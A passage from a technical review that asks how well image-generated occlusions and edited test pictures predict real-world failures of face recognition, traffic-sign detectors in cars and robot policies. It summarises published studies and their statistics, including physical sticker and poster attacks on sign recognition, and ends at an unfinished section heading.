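In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) came closer to testing a generated occluder. Their program, BEV2EGO, places generated pictures of two cars on a street plan, works out how they would look from the road, and uses a diffusion model to paint the surroundings. One car often partly hides the other. The team made 1,200 such scenes, each with nine random seeds, and measured how confidently several detectors found a car in the right place.

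No collection of real photographs showed cars in the same positions for comparison, so the researchers cut two cars out of photographs and slid one over the other, making 600 frames on six backgrounds. They compared these frames with the generated cars seen from the side and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 across different amounts of occlusion.

The 0.91 is an average across amounts of occlusion, which suggests that the detectors were ranked separately at each amount. If these were the five detectors that the paper analyses in most detail, 0.91 means that the two rankings typically differed by about one swap of adjacent detectors. That is good agreement, but the "real" frames were also made by cutting and pasting. The comparison shows that generated and photographed cars have similar effects when a program arranges them, but not that either matches the effect of a photograph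 of one car parked in front of another.

Ordinary accuracy was a poorer guide here than in IRUO. YOLOv5x6 had the highest standard detection score of the five detectors, 54.1, but came third on the generated scenes, behind detectors with standard scores of 46.7 and 52.4. Testing with generated scenes can therefore reveal something a standard benchmark doesn't. Part of the change in ranking may come from the scoring, though, since a detector that finds every car but reports low confidence does badly on Boreiko and colleagues' measure.

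### Real and simulated face masks

Pictures of the same people with both real and artificial occluders are rare in this field, but face recognition has them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, testers needed to know how much masks would disrupt passport checks, and many drew masks on existing photographs.

Damer, Boutros and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Face Recognition*, checked whether drawn masks were a fair test. They had 48 people record themselves with webcams on three days, with and without their own masks. A program then found the outline of each uncovered face and drew a plain blue mask on it. Four recognition systems and 12 people with experience in developing such systems compared masked faces with uncovered pictures of the same people and of others.

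The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. MegaMatcher is a commercial product, and the other three systems come from academic research.

| | No mask | Simulated mask | Real mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMatcher | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| ArcFace | 0.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| SphereFace | 2.5% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
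| VGGFace | 2.4% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| People, tightly cropped faces | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| People, more of the hair visible | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

MegaMatcher ranked first and ArcFace second with both real and simulated masks, but SphereFace and VGGFace swapped places. Simulated masks increased errors less than real masks did for every system, producing 98% of the real increase for SphereFace, 59% for MegaMatcher, 41% for ArcFace and 32% for VGGFace. A tester therefore couldn't use one system's ratio to correct the results of another.

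Whether simulated masks are harder or easier than real ones also depends on the threshold. Border gates need a strict threshold to limit false matches. When ArcFace was set to accept at most one impostor in a thousand, it rejected 5.5% of true matches with simulated masks and 4.3% with real ones, so the simulated masks were harder.

In *Masked Face Recognition*, some of the extra errors with real masks could come from the lighting. Half of the real-mask recordings had the room lights on, while the simulated masks were all added to pictures taken in daylight alone.

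Simulated masks also gave the wrong ranking of conditions. A border agency might consider keeping a masked photograph on file to compare with masked travellers. With real masks, using a masked reference raised ArcFace's equal error rate from 2.8% to 4.7% but lowered MegaMatcher's from 1.0% to 0.04%. *Extended evaluation of the effect of real and simulated masks* (2021), a companion study by Damer's team, reports that all three academic systems did worse with a masked reference when the masks were real and slightly better when they were simulated. MegaMatcher did better with real masks and worse with simulated ones, so the simulated test would have led to the wrong choice for all four systems.

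The team attributes this to the simulated masks being identical, which could let a system comparing two masked faces rely mainly on the visible part of each face. The same problem could affect a test that puts one snow layer on a hundred signs. Reusing the layer makes coverage easier to control but removes the variety of real snow.

Image quality scores might not distinguish simulated occlusions from real ones. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021) found that the quality scores for faces with real and simulated masks overlapped strongly, even though face recognition had lower equal error rates with simulated masks than with real ones, by 59% for ArcFace and 41% for a commercial system.

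In *Face masks and fake masks*, Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap. Sixty other people sent in photographs of themselves with and without their own masks, and a program added a surgical mask to the uncovered faces. The 311 viewers, 136 of whom were exceptionally skilled with faces, judged 89% of pairs correctly without masks, 83% with added masks and 81% with real ones. Four recognition algorithms also distinguished matching from non-matching faces less well with real masks.

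Coverage does not appear to explain why viewers were less accurate with real masks than with added ones. Real masks hid more of the face on average (48%, compared with 39% for added masks), but viewers were no less accurate on faces with larger masks, and the increase in covered area from the added mask to the real one didn't predict the loss in accuracy. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that real masks vary more in fit and add texture that disrupts recognition. Differences between the photographs could also explain the gap, since the real mask was in a separate picture and the added mask was on the original uncovered one.

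Their experiment also shows why real and added masks should be compared on the same people's faces. When they were, real masks did more harm than added ones. Two earlier studies by members of the team had suggested the opposite, but they used different faces. On a scale where higher numbers mean better discrimination, real masks lowered viewers' scores from 1.10 to 1.03 in one study, and added masks lowered them from 2.74 to 1.80 in the other. The faces in the first study were so difficult even without masks that scores had little room to fall.

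The masks in these studies were drawn or pasted on by fixed rules. A diffusion model could add folds, shadows and varied fabrics, which might narrow the gap.

### Matching snowy signs one by one

A similar comparison for signs would start with a photograph of a sign partly covered by real snow. The tester would photograph the sign again from the same spot after the snow melts, in similar light. An image model would then paint snow on the clean photograph inside the traced outline of the real snow, so that the real and generated snow cover the same part of the sign.

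Suppose a detector misses 60 of 200 signs under real snow and 52 under generated snow. It misses 40 signs in both versions, 20 only under real snow and 12 only under generated snow. The failure rates are 30% and 26%. The formula for the uncertainty of a sham edit also applies here and gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference. The failure rate under real snow could therefore be from about 1.5 points lower to 9.5 points higher than under generated snow.

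An ordinary significance test would find no difference, but this isn't evidence that the rates match. To claim a match, the tester has to choose an acceptable difference in advance, such as 3 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the two versions still disagreed on 16% of signs, the tester would need about 1,900 pairs of photographs for an 80% chance of showing a match, even if the true difference were zero.

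It also matters which signs the detector misses. Of the 60 signs it missed under real snow, it also missed 40 under generated snow. An engineer who worked only from the generated failures would have overlooked the other 20. Two sets of pictures with the same failure rate could have even fewer missed signs in common.

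## What changes when the occluder is made and placed on a road

A photograph shows a snow-covered sign from one place at one moment, but a car's camera records it many times as the car approaches, and some cars also store signs they recognised much earlier. To find out how a car would behave, a tester has to make the occluder, put it on a sign and drive past. The *synthetic-to-physical gap* is the difference between a system's performance on edited images and in matching physical trials.

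No published study seems to have measured this gap for generated snow or dirt by comparing the same covering in an edited image and on a real sign. The closest road tests used printed patterns, most of which were found by searching for ones that cause errors. These tests are better evidence of what changes when a pattern is placed on a road than of how often ordinary snow makes a car miss a sign.

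### Printing, thickness and shadow

A sticker is the easiest occluder to transfer from an edited image, because the tester can print it. The printed colours will differ somewhat from those on the screen, because inks can't reproduce every screen colour. What the camera records also depends on the daylight, the gloss of the sticker and the exposure. These colour changes hardly matter for an ordinary sticker over the letters, which hides them in any shade, but even small ones can undo the tuning of a pattern that a search has fitted to one vision system. Coarser patterns can still work when printed cheaply, as the Tesla test by Sato's team showed.

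Snow and branches also have depth, which a flat edit leaves out. If the front of an occluder is a distance $g$ in front of the sign, it appears to shift sideways across the sign by about

$$\text{shift} = g\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where $X$ is how far the sign stands to the side of the camera's path and $Z$ is the distance still to drive. Suppose a stop sign 75 cm wide stands 4 metres to the side. The front of a 3 cm layer of snow shifts by about 0.2 cm when the car is 50 metres away and by 1 cm at 12.5 metres. A branch half a metre in front of the sign shifts by 4 cm and then by 16 cm, about a fifth of the sign's width.

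The shadows differ in the same way. When the winter sun shines straight at the sign from 25 degrees above the horizon, the snow casts a shadow 1.4 cm long on the metal below it, while the branch's shadow falls 23 cm lower than the branch. A flat edit is therefore a fair imitation of a sticker or a thin layer of snow, but for a branch, the tester has to position both the branch and its shadow correctly in every frame.

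### Headlights

Traffic signs have a retroreflective coating, which sends light from headlights back towards the car instead of scattering it in all directions, but the coating wears out. In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) used a laser scanner to estimate how well 462 signs in Columbia, Missouri, still reflected light. They flagged 68 of them, about 15%, for immediate replacement. They note that signs usually lose colour and reflectivity together.

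Snow, mud and ordinary stickers have no such coating. In daylight, white snow can be hard to tell apart from white letters. Under headlights, the letters may shine while the snow looks grey, which could make the uncovered part of the word easier to read. On a worn sign, the contrast would be weaker. An image editor that darkens a daytime photograph may not reproduce these effects, so a night test needs clean photographs taken with the headlights on, and some real examples to compare with the edited ones.

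### Distance, angle and motion blur

A sign can be as small as 10 × 10 pixels at 200 metres, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the same sign would be 40 pixels wide at 50 metres and 160 at 12.5 metres. A test that uses only close views of 160-pixel signs therefore covers only the last 0.9 seconds of the approach for a car travelling at 50 km/h.

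As distance increases, small occluders disappear before the sign does. If the sign is 75 cm wide, a 5 cm sticker spans about 11 pixels at 12.5 metres, fewer than 3 at 50 metres and less than one at 200 metres. A large patch of snow still changes the sign's outline at long range, but the camera no longer resolves the snow's texture, which takes up much of an image model's work.

Motion blur increases as the car gets closer. For a camera facing straight ahead, the blur as a share of the sign's width is

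$$\frac{b}{w}=\frac{X\,v\,\tau}{W\,Z},$$

where $b$ and $w$ are the blur and the sign's width in pixels, $v$ is the car's speed, $\tau$ is the exposure time and $W$ is the real width of the sign. At 50 km/h, with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the 160-pixel sign smears by about 9 pixels at 12.5 metres. At 50 metres the smear is less than one pixel. In bright daylight the exposure might be ten times shorter and the blur ten times smaller, so blur matters most at night, when cameras need more time to collect light.

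A tester can shrink edited images to simulate distance, and can also blur them, but the snow has to be added first so that it shrinks and blurs along with the sign. Sharp snow on a blurred sign would give the system a clue that it wouldn't have on a real road.

### Generated damage on a printed sign

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvWT, a program that generates rust, cracks, fading and dirt on pictures of traffic signs and varies the damage until a classifier misreads the sign. It succeeded on 91.4% of the pictures in one collection and 93.3% in another, averaged over eight classifiers. These rates are for worst cases found by a search, and the team had set the maximum strength of the damage to reach about 98% success on its test pictures.

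Real damage did much less harm than AdvWT's generated damage. A classifier trained without any artificial damage still recognised 90.1% of a set of real damaged signs, so it failed on roughly one in ten, compared with nine in ten of the generated signs. The real and generated signs were different pictures, so the figures don't give an exact ratio, but the gap is large enough to make AdvWT's success rate far too pessimistic as a forecast for worn signs. AdvWT's pictures do seem to resemble real damage closely enough to be useful for training. Training on them raised accuracy on the real signs to 95.4%, compared with 93.4% for training on ordinary computed corruptions.

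For the physical test, Irshad's team printed a clean and a damaged version of a "50" speed-limit sign, photographed them with a phone indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles, and ran a classifier on the photographs. The damage could still cause errors after the sign was printed and photographed with a second camera. The team reports example photographs with the classifier's answers but no success rate, so the results don't show how reliably the damage causes errors.

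A print of a rusty sign is a flat sheet of paper. It lacks the roughness of real rust, the bent metal of a real dent, and the way worn coating reflects headlights differently from the coating around it. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that AdvWT models only the damage's appearance and leaves out bending and how materials change with the light. Their test therefore covers printing, distance and angle, but few of the other ways a generated occluder could differ from a real one.

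### Posters that cars read as signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed outdoor measurements of a generated pattern. Its method, DiffSign, produces posters that vision systems take for traffic signs but people mostly don't. One shows a ghost where a stop sign would have its lettering.

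DiffSign's posters make the system report a sign where there is none, which is the opposite of missing a sign covered by snow. A high success rate for these posters shows how well the details of a generated picture survive on a real road, but it doesn't show that generated snow can hide a sign.

Ma's team printed the patterns as posters 60 cm square and filmed them at distances from 30 metres down to zero, at several angles and in three kinds of light. The camera had the same focal length and resolution as those in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The table gives the share of video frames in which a detector reported the intended sign.

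| Light | Stop sign | 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall figure was 83.3%, but the results for the two signs differed greatly. Ma and colleagues suggest that poor visibility explains the drop at night, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the speed-limit poster worked almost as well at night as in sunshine. The two posters had different patterns, and the detectors for the two signs were trained on different sets of photographs. Either difference could have made the stop-sign result more sensitive to light.

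Distance also mattered more for some detectors than for others. In sunshine and from straight ahead, an older detector, YOLOv4, reported a stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Faster R-CNN reported one in every frame at every distance. A physical trial at one distance could have made the two look equally easy to fool.

The team then drove two production cars past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each position of the poster. They tested one car with the speed limit sign and the other with a "children crossing" sign. The false sign appeared on the cars' displays in 97% of the passes. This is a percentage of passes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 83.3%, which is a percentage of frames.

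### Stickers on stop signs, from research models to cars

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made object detectors miss real stop signs by putting printed stickers on the signs. Their work drew wide attention as a warning about self-driving cars, although they tested research models, not the systems in cars on sale. Later studies reported higher success rates, including *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

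In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested all three methods on four recent cars from leading brands in the US. They rebuilt the stickers from the published descriptions because no earlier team had released its code. They designed each sticker on two freely available detectors, then tried it on the cars, whose software they couldn't inspect. On sunny afternoons, a driver approached each sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away on the empty roof of a car park. They counted a sticker as successful if the car failed to display the sign by the time a driver would need it.

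Two kinds of sign, three methods, two detectors and the functions each car offered made 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three passes. Two combinations hid the sign on all three passes and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The earlier studies had reported an average of 51.6% when they tested stickers made for one research model on another. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but its stickers hid no signs from any of the four cars.

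Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which recognised speed-limit signs despite every sticker. So a sticker could work every time against one function of one car and fail against everything else in the test. Eykholt's method had the lowest published rate of the three, 18.9%, but accounted for one of the two successes, so the published rates were a poor guide to which methods would work.

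A sticker that fails on all three passes could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 28 failures together are much stronger evidence, although combinations on the same car aren't independent. They show that success on a research model doesn't predict success on a production car, but not that production cars cope well with snow. A sticker tuned to one network leaves most of the sign visible and can lose its effect on another network, whereas snow that covers the word and the outline hides them from every network.

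### One clear view can be enough

Memory may explain part of the difference between research models and cars. Wang and colleagues put a sign in view of each parked car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial, whereas ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds.

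The team calls this *spatial memorization*. The car stores the sign with its location and clears it only after passing that location, however long that takes. This helps a great deal when a sign is partly covered, because the car needs to recognise it only once. It also makes a false sign such as a DiffSign poster more harmful, since the car will store the sign after a single mistaken detection.

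Suppose a car approaches a stop sign from 50 metres away, and snow makes its detector miss the sign in every frame until 25 metres and in none after that. If each half of the approach contributes the same number of frames, the per-frame failure rate is 50%. But the car recognises the sign in the second half of every approach, so the per-approach failure rate is zero. A poster that made the detector report a false sign in the same half of the frames would put that sign on the car's display on every approach.

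More generally, divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise a sign and store it. If $q_i$ is the chance that the car fails to recognise the sign in stretch $i$, and the stretches are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign missed on the approach}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} q_i .$$

If the car has a 50% chance of missing the sign in each of five stretches, it misses the sign in all five on $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, of approaches. A poster with a 50% chance of fooling the car in each stretch fools it at least once on $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%, of approaches. Ma and colleagues therefore expect their stop-sign poster to fool a car with such a memory even at night, when it worked in fewer than half of the frames, but they tested the production cars only during the day.

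The number of stretches depends on speed. If the car can first detect the sign at distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store it, then $m=d/(vt)$. Wang's team measured failure rates $f_i$ in $n$ equal ranges of distance and adjusted the formula to match:

$$P(\text{sign missed on the approach}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} .$$

They applied it to printed stickers filmed outdoors, using detectors that the sticker designers had full access to. The bottom row averages the formula over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of up to one second.

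| Distance | Eykholt's method | *Seeing isn't Believing* | *Fooling the Eyes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| **Average per frame** | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| **Calculated per approach** | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

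The team calculated the bottom row from the footage rather than measuring it on real drives. Eykholt's sticker hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only a tenth of the frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that keeps signs in memory once detected would usually have registered it.

Speed may also have affected the tests on the car-park roof. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but about 3 seconds at 35. If a sticker had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at the lower speed and 73% at the higher one. The low success rate at 5 miles per hour might therefore understate the risk in normal traffic.

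Memory can't explain all of the failures, though. The fourth car kept no sign in memory for more than 20 seconds, but none of the six stickers the team tested against it worked either. Differences between the cars' networks and the research models probably matter too.

### Why snow can defeat the memory

The formula assumes that failures in different stretches are independent. That is doubtful for snow, which hides the same letters as the car approaches. Suppose a detector misses 30% of all frames of snowy signs. If the misses are independent across five stretches, the car misses only $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the signs. If they all come from 30% of the signs, which the detector can't recognise from any distance, the car misses that 30%, and remembering earlier frames doesn't help.

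The same per-frame result is therefore compatible with per-approach failure rates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. To narrow that range, a tester has to edit a whole approach instead of separate photographs, keep the snow fixed to the sign in every frame, and count the approaches on which the system never recognises the sign. If a car can store a sign after recognising it in a single stretch, the per-approach failure rate can't be higher than the failure rate in the stretch where the sign is easiest to recognise, so the closest or clearest part of the approach is a good place to start.

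Memory could also preserve a mistake. If snow covers part of an 80 sign and the car reads it as a 30 from far away, the car could keep the wrong limit unless a later, better reading replaces it. Wang and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

### Evidence from ordinary driving

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid the problems of printing and staging. Lazar and colleagues evaluated a system that combines a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, on 221,068 recorded sequences. The recordings came from more than 60 countries. The team counted the signs that people had marked and the system had failed to detect:

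$$\text{miss ratio}=\frac{\text{signs missed}}{\text{signs found}+\text{signs missed}} .$$

The result was 0.49%. On a separate set of recordings, which the team chose for their varying traffic, fast changes of view and frequent occlusion, the detector found only 73% of the signs when working on single frames. Linking the detections over time raised this to 74% and reduced false detections. The second set was deliberately hard, so the two results aren't a fair comparison, but some of the difference probably comes from a car having many chances to find each sign.

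The 0.49% miss ratio could understate how often snow-covered signs cause problems, because it measures whether the system found a sign, not whether it read the sign correctly. It also excludes any sign so thickly covered that the people marking the recordings overlooked it. A car with only a camera might do worse, because the laser scanner picks up strong reflections from the signs' coating, even in the dark. Snow lying on a sign could block those reflections.

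A system could miss a smaller share of signs in heavy snow than in clear weather even if snow on a sign makes it harder to detect. Falling snow doesn't always cover the signs, and the snowy drives may take place on different roads, with larger or fewer signs.

Miss ratios broken down by how much of each sign is hidden would be more useful, because a tester could then compare generated occlusions with real ones at similar coverage. Lazar's system already marks whether a sign is readable and separately sorts signs into five levels of occlusion, from 0% to 100%, although steps of 25 percentage points are coarse.

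The Qualcomm study also shows that a detector's scores can differ between two sets of real recordings. A detector trained on a public European collection had an average precision of 0.55 on that collection (1 is perfect) but 0.38 on Qualcomm's recordings, although both used the same sensor set-up. Training on Qualcomm's data raised the second score to 0.65. If a tester edits photographs from one country and runs the physical trials in another, some of the measured gap may not come from the editing. The clean photographs should therefore show the same signs as the trials, on the same roads and through the same camera.

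*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) brings together more than a million pictures of signs in 454 categories from around the world. One part of its benchmark tests recognition when signs are unclear, for example because of blur, distance or occlusion. The pictures are cropped to the signs, so the benchmark tests whether a model can identify a sign that has already been detected. The field experiment demonstrates map-making on a real road, using recognised signs to add traffic rules to a map. It doesn't make a controlled comparison of clean and covered signs, so it can't provide the missing measurement of the synthetic-to-physical gap.

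## Using synthetic tests to predict and reduce physical trials

Testing ten kinds of occluder at five levels of coverage in four kinds of light would mean 200 conditions, and 20 physical trials of each would take 4,000 drives. Running a detector on edited images of the same conditions is far less work. Even if the results don't match those on the road, they may show which conditions to try there first, and a statistical correction can combine them with results from a small number of drives. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from robot arms, because a laboratory can run hundreds of trials on one table, and very little of it concerns occlusion.

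### Predicting a robot's success from edited pictures

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a Google DeepMind method meant to predict how often a robot arm would fail in unfamiliar conditions without physically testing it in them. The arm picked up blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit from a pink mat, using one camera overhead and one on its wrist. Its *policy*, the neural network that turns camera images into movements, had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions.

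RoboART measures how unusual an edited picture is for the policy and treats an unusual picture as a likely failure. It can't check the policy's answers directly, as a tester can with a stop-sign detector, because a still picture doesn't show whether the arm will go on to grasp the toy.

The program starts with camera pictures from the start of normal attempts. For each new condition, Google's image model Imagen 3 makes four edited versions of a picture from a written request, such as adding a large black bin at the edge of the mat. A vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, compares the four with the original and picks the best, or rejects them all. The team produced 100 edited pictures per condition.

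The program then takes the embedding $\phi(o)$ that the policy itself computes from each edited picture $o$ before choosing a movement. It finds the $k$ normal pictures $o_j$ with the most similar embeddings and averages the distances to them:

$$s(o)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_j)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_j)\|}\right).$$

Each distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Using the policy's own embedding should help, because a change that is obvious to a person but makes no difference to the policy should hardly move the embedding.

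Next, the program needs a threshold $\tau$ above which a picture counts as anomalous. It uses conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds by ranking known examples. If $n$ is the number of normal pictures set aside for this purpose and $R_{\text{normal}}$ is the success rate under normal conditions, then

$$\tau = \text{the } m\text{-th smallest score among them},\qquad m=\lceil (n+1)\,R_{\text{normal}}\rceil .$$

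With 70 pictures and a success rate of 65%, $m$ is 46.15 rounded up, or 47, so 23 of the 70 normal pictures count as anomalous. The predicted success rate in a new condition $f$ is one minus the anomaly rate $\alpha_f$, the share of its edited pictures that score above the threshold:

$$\hat R_f = 1-\alpha_f .$$

If 40 of 100 pictures with blue light are anomalous, the prediction is 60%.

Conformal prediction guarantees only that a new picture taken under normal conditions has at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the arm may still succeed when a picture exceeds it. The 23 anomalous pictures may not come from the failed attempts, because the threshold only makes the two totals agree. Only physical trials can show whether the anomaly rate tracks the failure rate in other conditions.

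### How well the predictions matched 500 trials

Majumdar's team ran two policies in 12 conditions, with at least 20 trials of each policy in each condition and more than 500 in total. One policy used a diffusion model for all its movements, while the other, a hybrid, used a conventional motion planner for the longer ones. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of mat, four added objects (a black bin, a white bin, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table, and a table of a different height.

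The table compares predicted and measured success rates across 12 conditions. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order of the conditions matches the measured order, and the mean error is the average difference between the two rates. For the lower two rows, the team replaced the edited pictures with about 20 real ones per condition, taken at the start of the physical trials.

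| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures: rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited pictures: mean error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real pictures: rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real pictures: mean error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The method correctly predicted at least one unexpected result. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the hybrid policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference.

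Twenty trials are too few to judge the errors precisely. If the true success rate is between 50% and 65%, a rate measured from 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 points, so even a perfect prediction would be off by about 9 points on average. The hybrid policy's 10-point error is close to that. The team also considers the diffusion policy's 19-point error roughly within the noise, but it is about twice what noise alone would produce on average.

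The correlations also depend on the settings. Across the combinations of $k$ and the number of normal pictures that the team tried, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy (median 0.69) and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy (median about 0.60). Someone using the method on a new robot would have to choose the settings before running any physical trials, so the medians are a better guide to what to expect.

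Real pictures didn't make the predictions more accurate. This suggests that the weak point is predicting failure from how unusual a picture is, and that better image editing might not help much. The comparison is rough, since there were only a fifth as many real pictures as edited ones. The team also had to adjust the threshold for the diffusion policy, because the standard one marked most of the real pictures as anomalous. It entered a normal success rate of 80% instead of 65%, so the 0.21 in the last column isn't purely a prediction.

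RoboART is weak evidence about occlusion. The four added objects partly hid other objects in the physical trials, but the published prompts for the bins and the candle specified that they should not cover anything on the mat. The hybrid policy coped fairly well with the four objects, as predicted, but the prediction may have been based on edited images in which the objects hid nothing.

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The edits for coloured light didn't change the shadows the way real lamps would. The image model also edited the overhead and wrist pictures separately, so the same bin could have a different shape or position in each. And no picture can show a change in something invisible, such as the weight of a can.

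The rankings were still useful. The team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance (blue light, a blue mat and the changed table height) and trained the hybrid policy further. Its success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold with the other colours of light and mat, for which the team had collected no new demonstrations, so choosing slightly different hard conditions might have worked just as well.

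### Letting the robot act in a generated video

Ten months later, another Google DeepMind team simulated the whole attempt instead of judging its first picture. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained the company's video generator, Veo 2, as a *world model*, which takes the current camera pictures and the robot's planned movements and generates what the cameras would record next. The policy responds to the generated pictures with new movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

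To create a new condition, the team edited the overhead picture with an image model, then used a second version of Veo to generate matching views from the other three cameras. This addresses the problem of inconsistent views in RoboART. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real props as closely as it could. It put coloured cloths on the table, added small or large soft toys as distractions, or asked the robot to pick up an unfamiliar object. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials in total, including those in ordinary scenes.

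For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that soft toys would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real trials agreed. The team also reported a score for wrong orderings, the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbb 1[\text{the prediction puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

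Here $R_i$ is the real success rate in condition $i$, so ranking two conditions in the wrong order adds little to the metric if their real rates are close. The value was 0.06. With four conditions, a single swapped pair whose real rates differ by 12 points would produce this value.

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and real rates follow a straight line, was 0.86. If it covers only the four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. Like a ranking, a Pearson correlation can also be perfect when every prediction is too low, and here every prediction was too low. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding something else.

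Other world models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports this for both of the models it compared, although it had only five real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a conventional simulator as its reference rather than a real robot, traces such errors to videos in which the robot completes a grasp that should have failed. The line fitted to the older world models' predictions was $0.919x+0.087$, where $x$ is the reference success rate. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. The error is largest for the worst policies, where overconfidence does the most harm.

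Some recent correlations with real robot results are close to perfect. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. But as with the recognition models that Kassaw's team ranked, high correlations are easier to get when the policies differ a lot. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that behaves in new ways.

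For an occlusion test, it also matters whether the policy acts on the generated pictures, because an occluder causes failures by changing which movements the policy chooses. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the first picture and the policy's whole sequence of movements, and predicted the outcome. This tests how well the model predicts the result of given movements, such as a gripper closing on a cup, but not how an occluder would change those movements.

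Seemingly minor technical settings can reverse a result. With only two denoising steps per picture, some of the world models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot. *WorldFailBench* (2026) points out that a policy can have the same success rate in two environments but fail in different ways in each.

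### The same approach with cars

Fewer comparisons have been published for cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the company's driving policy in a generated world and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both, for dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and for late braking (−0.84). The correlations are presumably negative because the simulator's score rises as the fault becomes rarer. Xiaomi produced these results itself, using only six versions of its own policy.

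Two other studies tested something closer to a sham edit by showing a driving system both a recorded scene and a re-rendered version of it. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the planned position four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. In *RealEngine* (2025), a score for the quality of the planned route differed by about 1%. The rendering itself therefore seems to have little effect on these systems. Neither comparison added an occluder, so they can't show whether generated snow affects the systems as real snow does.

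Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose that developers validate a world model in stages before trusting it. The video must look plausible, then respond to the car's actions, then stay accurate within stated limits. The developer must then be able to tell the simulator's faults from the policy's, and finally show that results inside those limits agree with real ones. When the team tried the early stages on two driving world models, the one with the better-looking video followed the car's actions less well.

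### Correcting edited tests with a few physical trials

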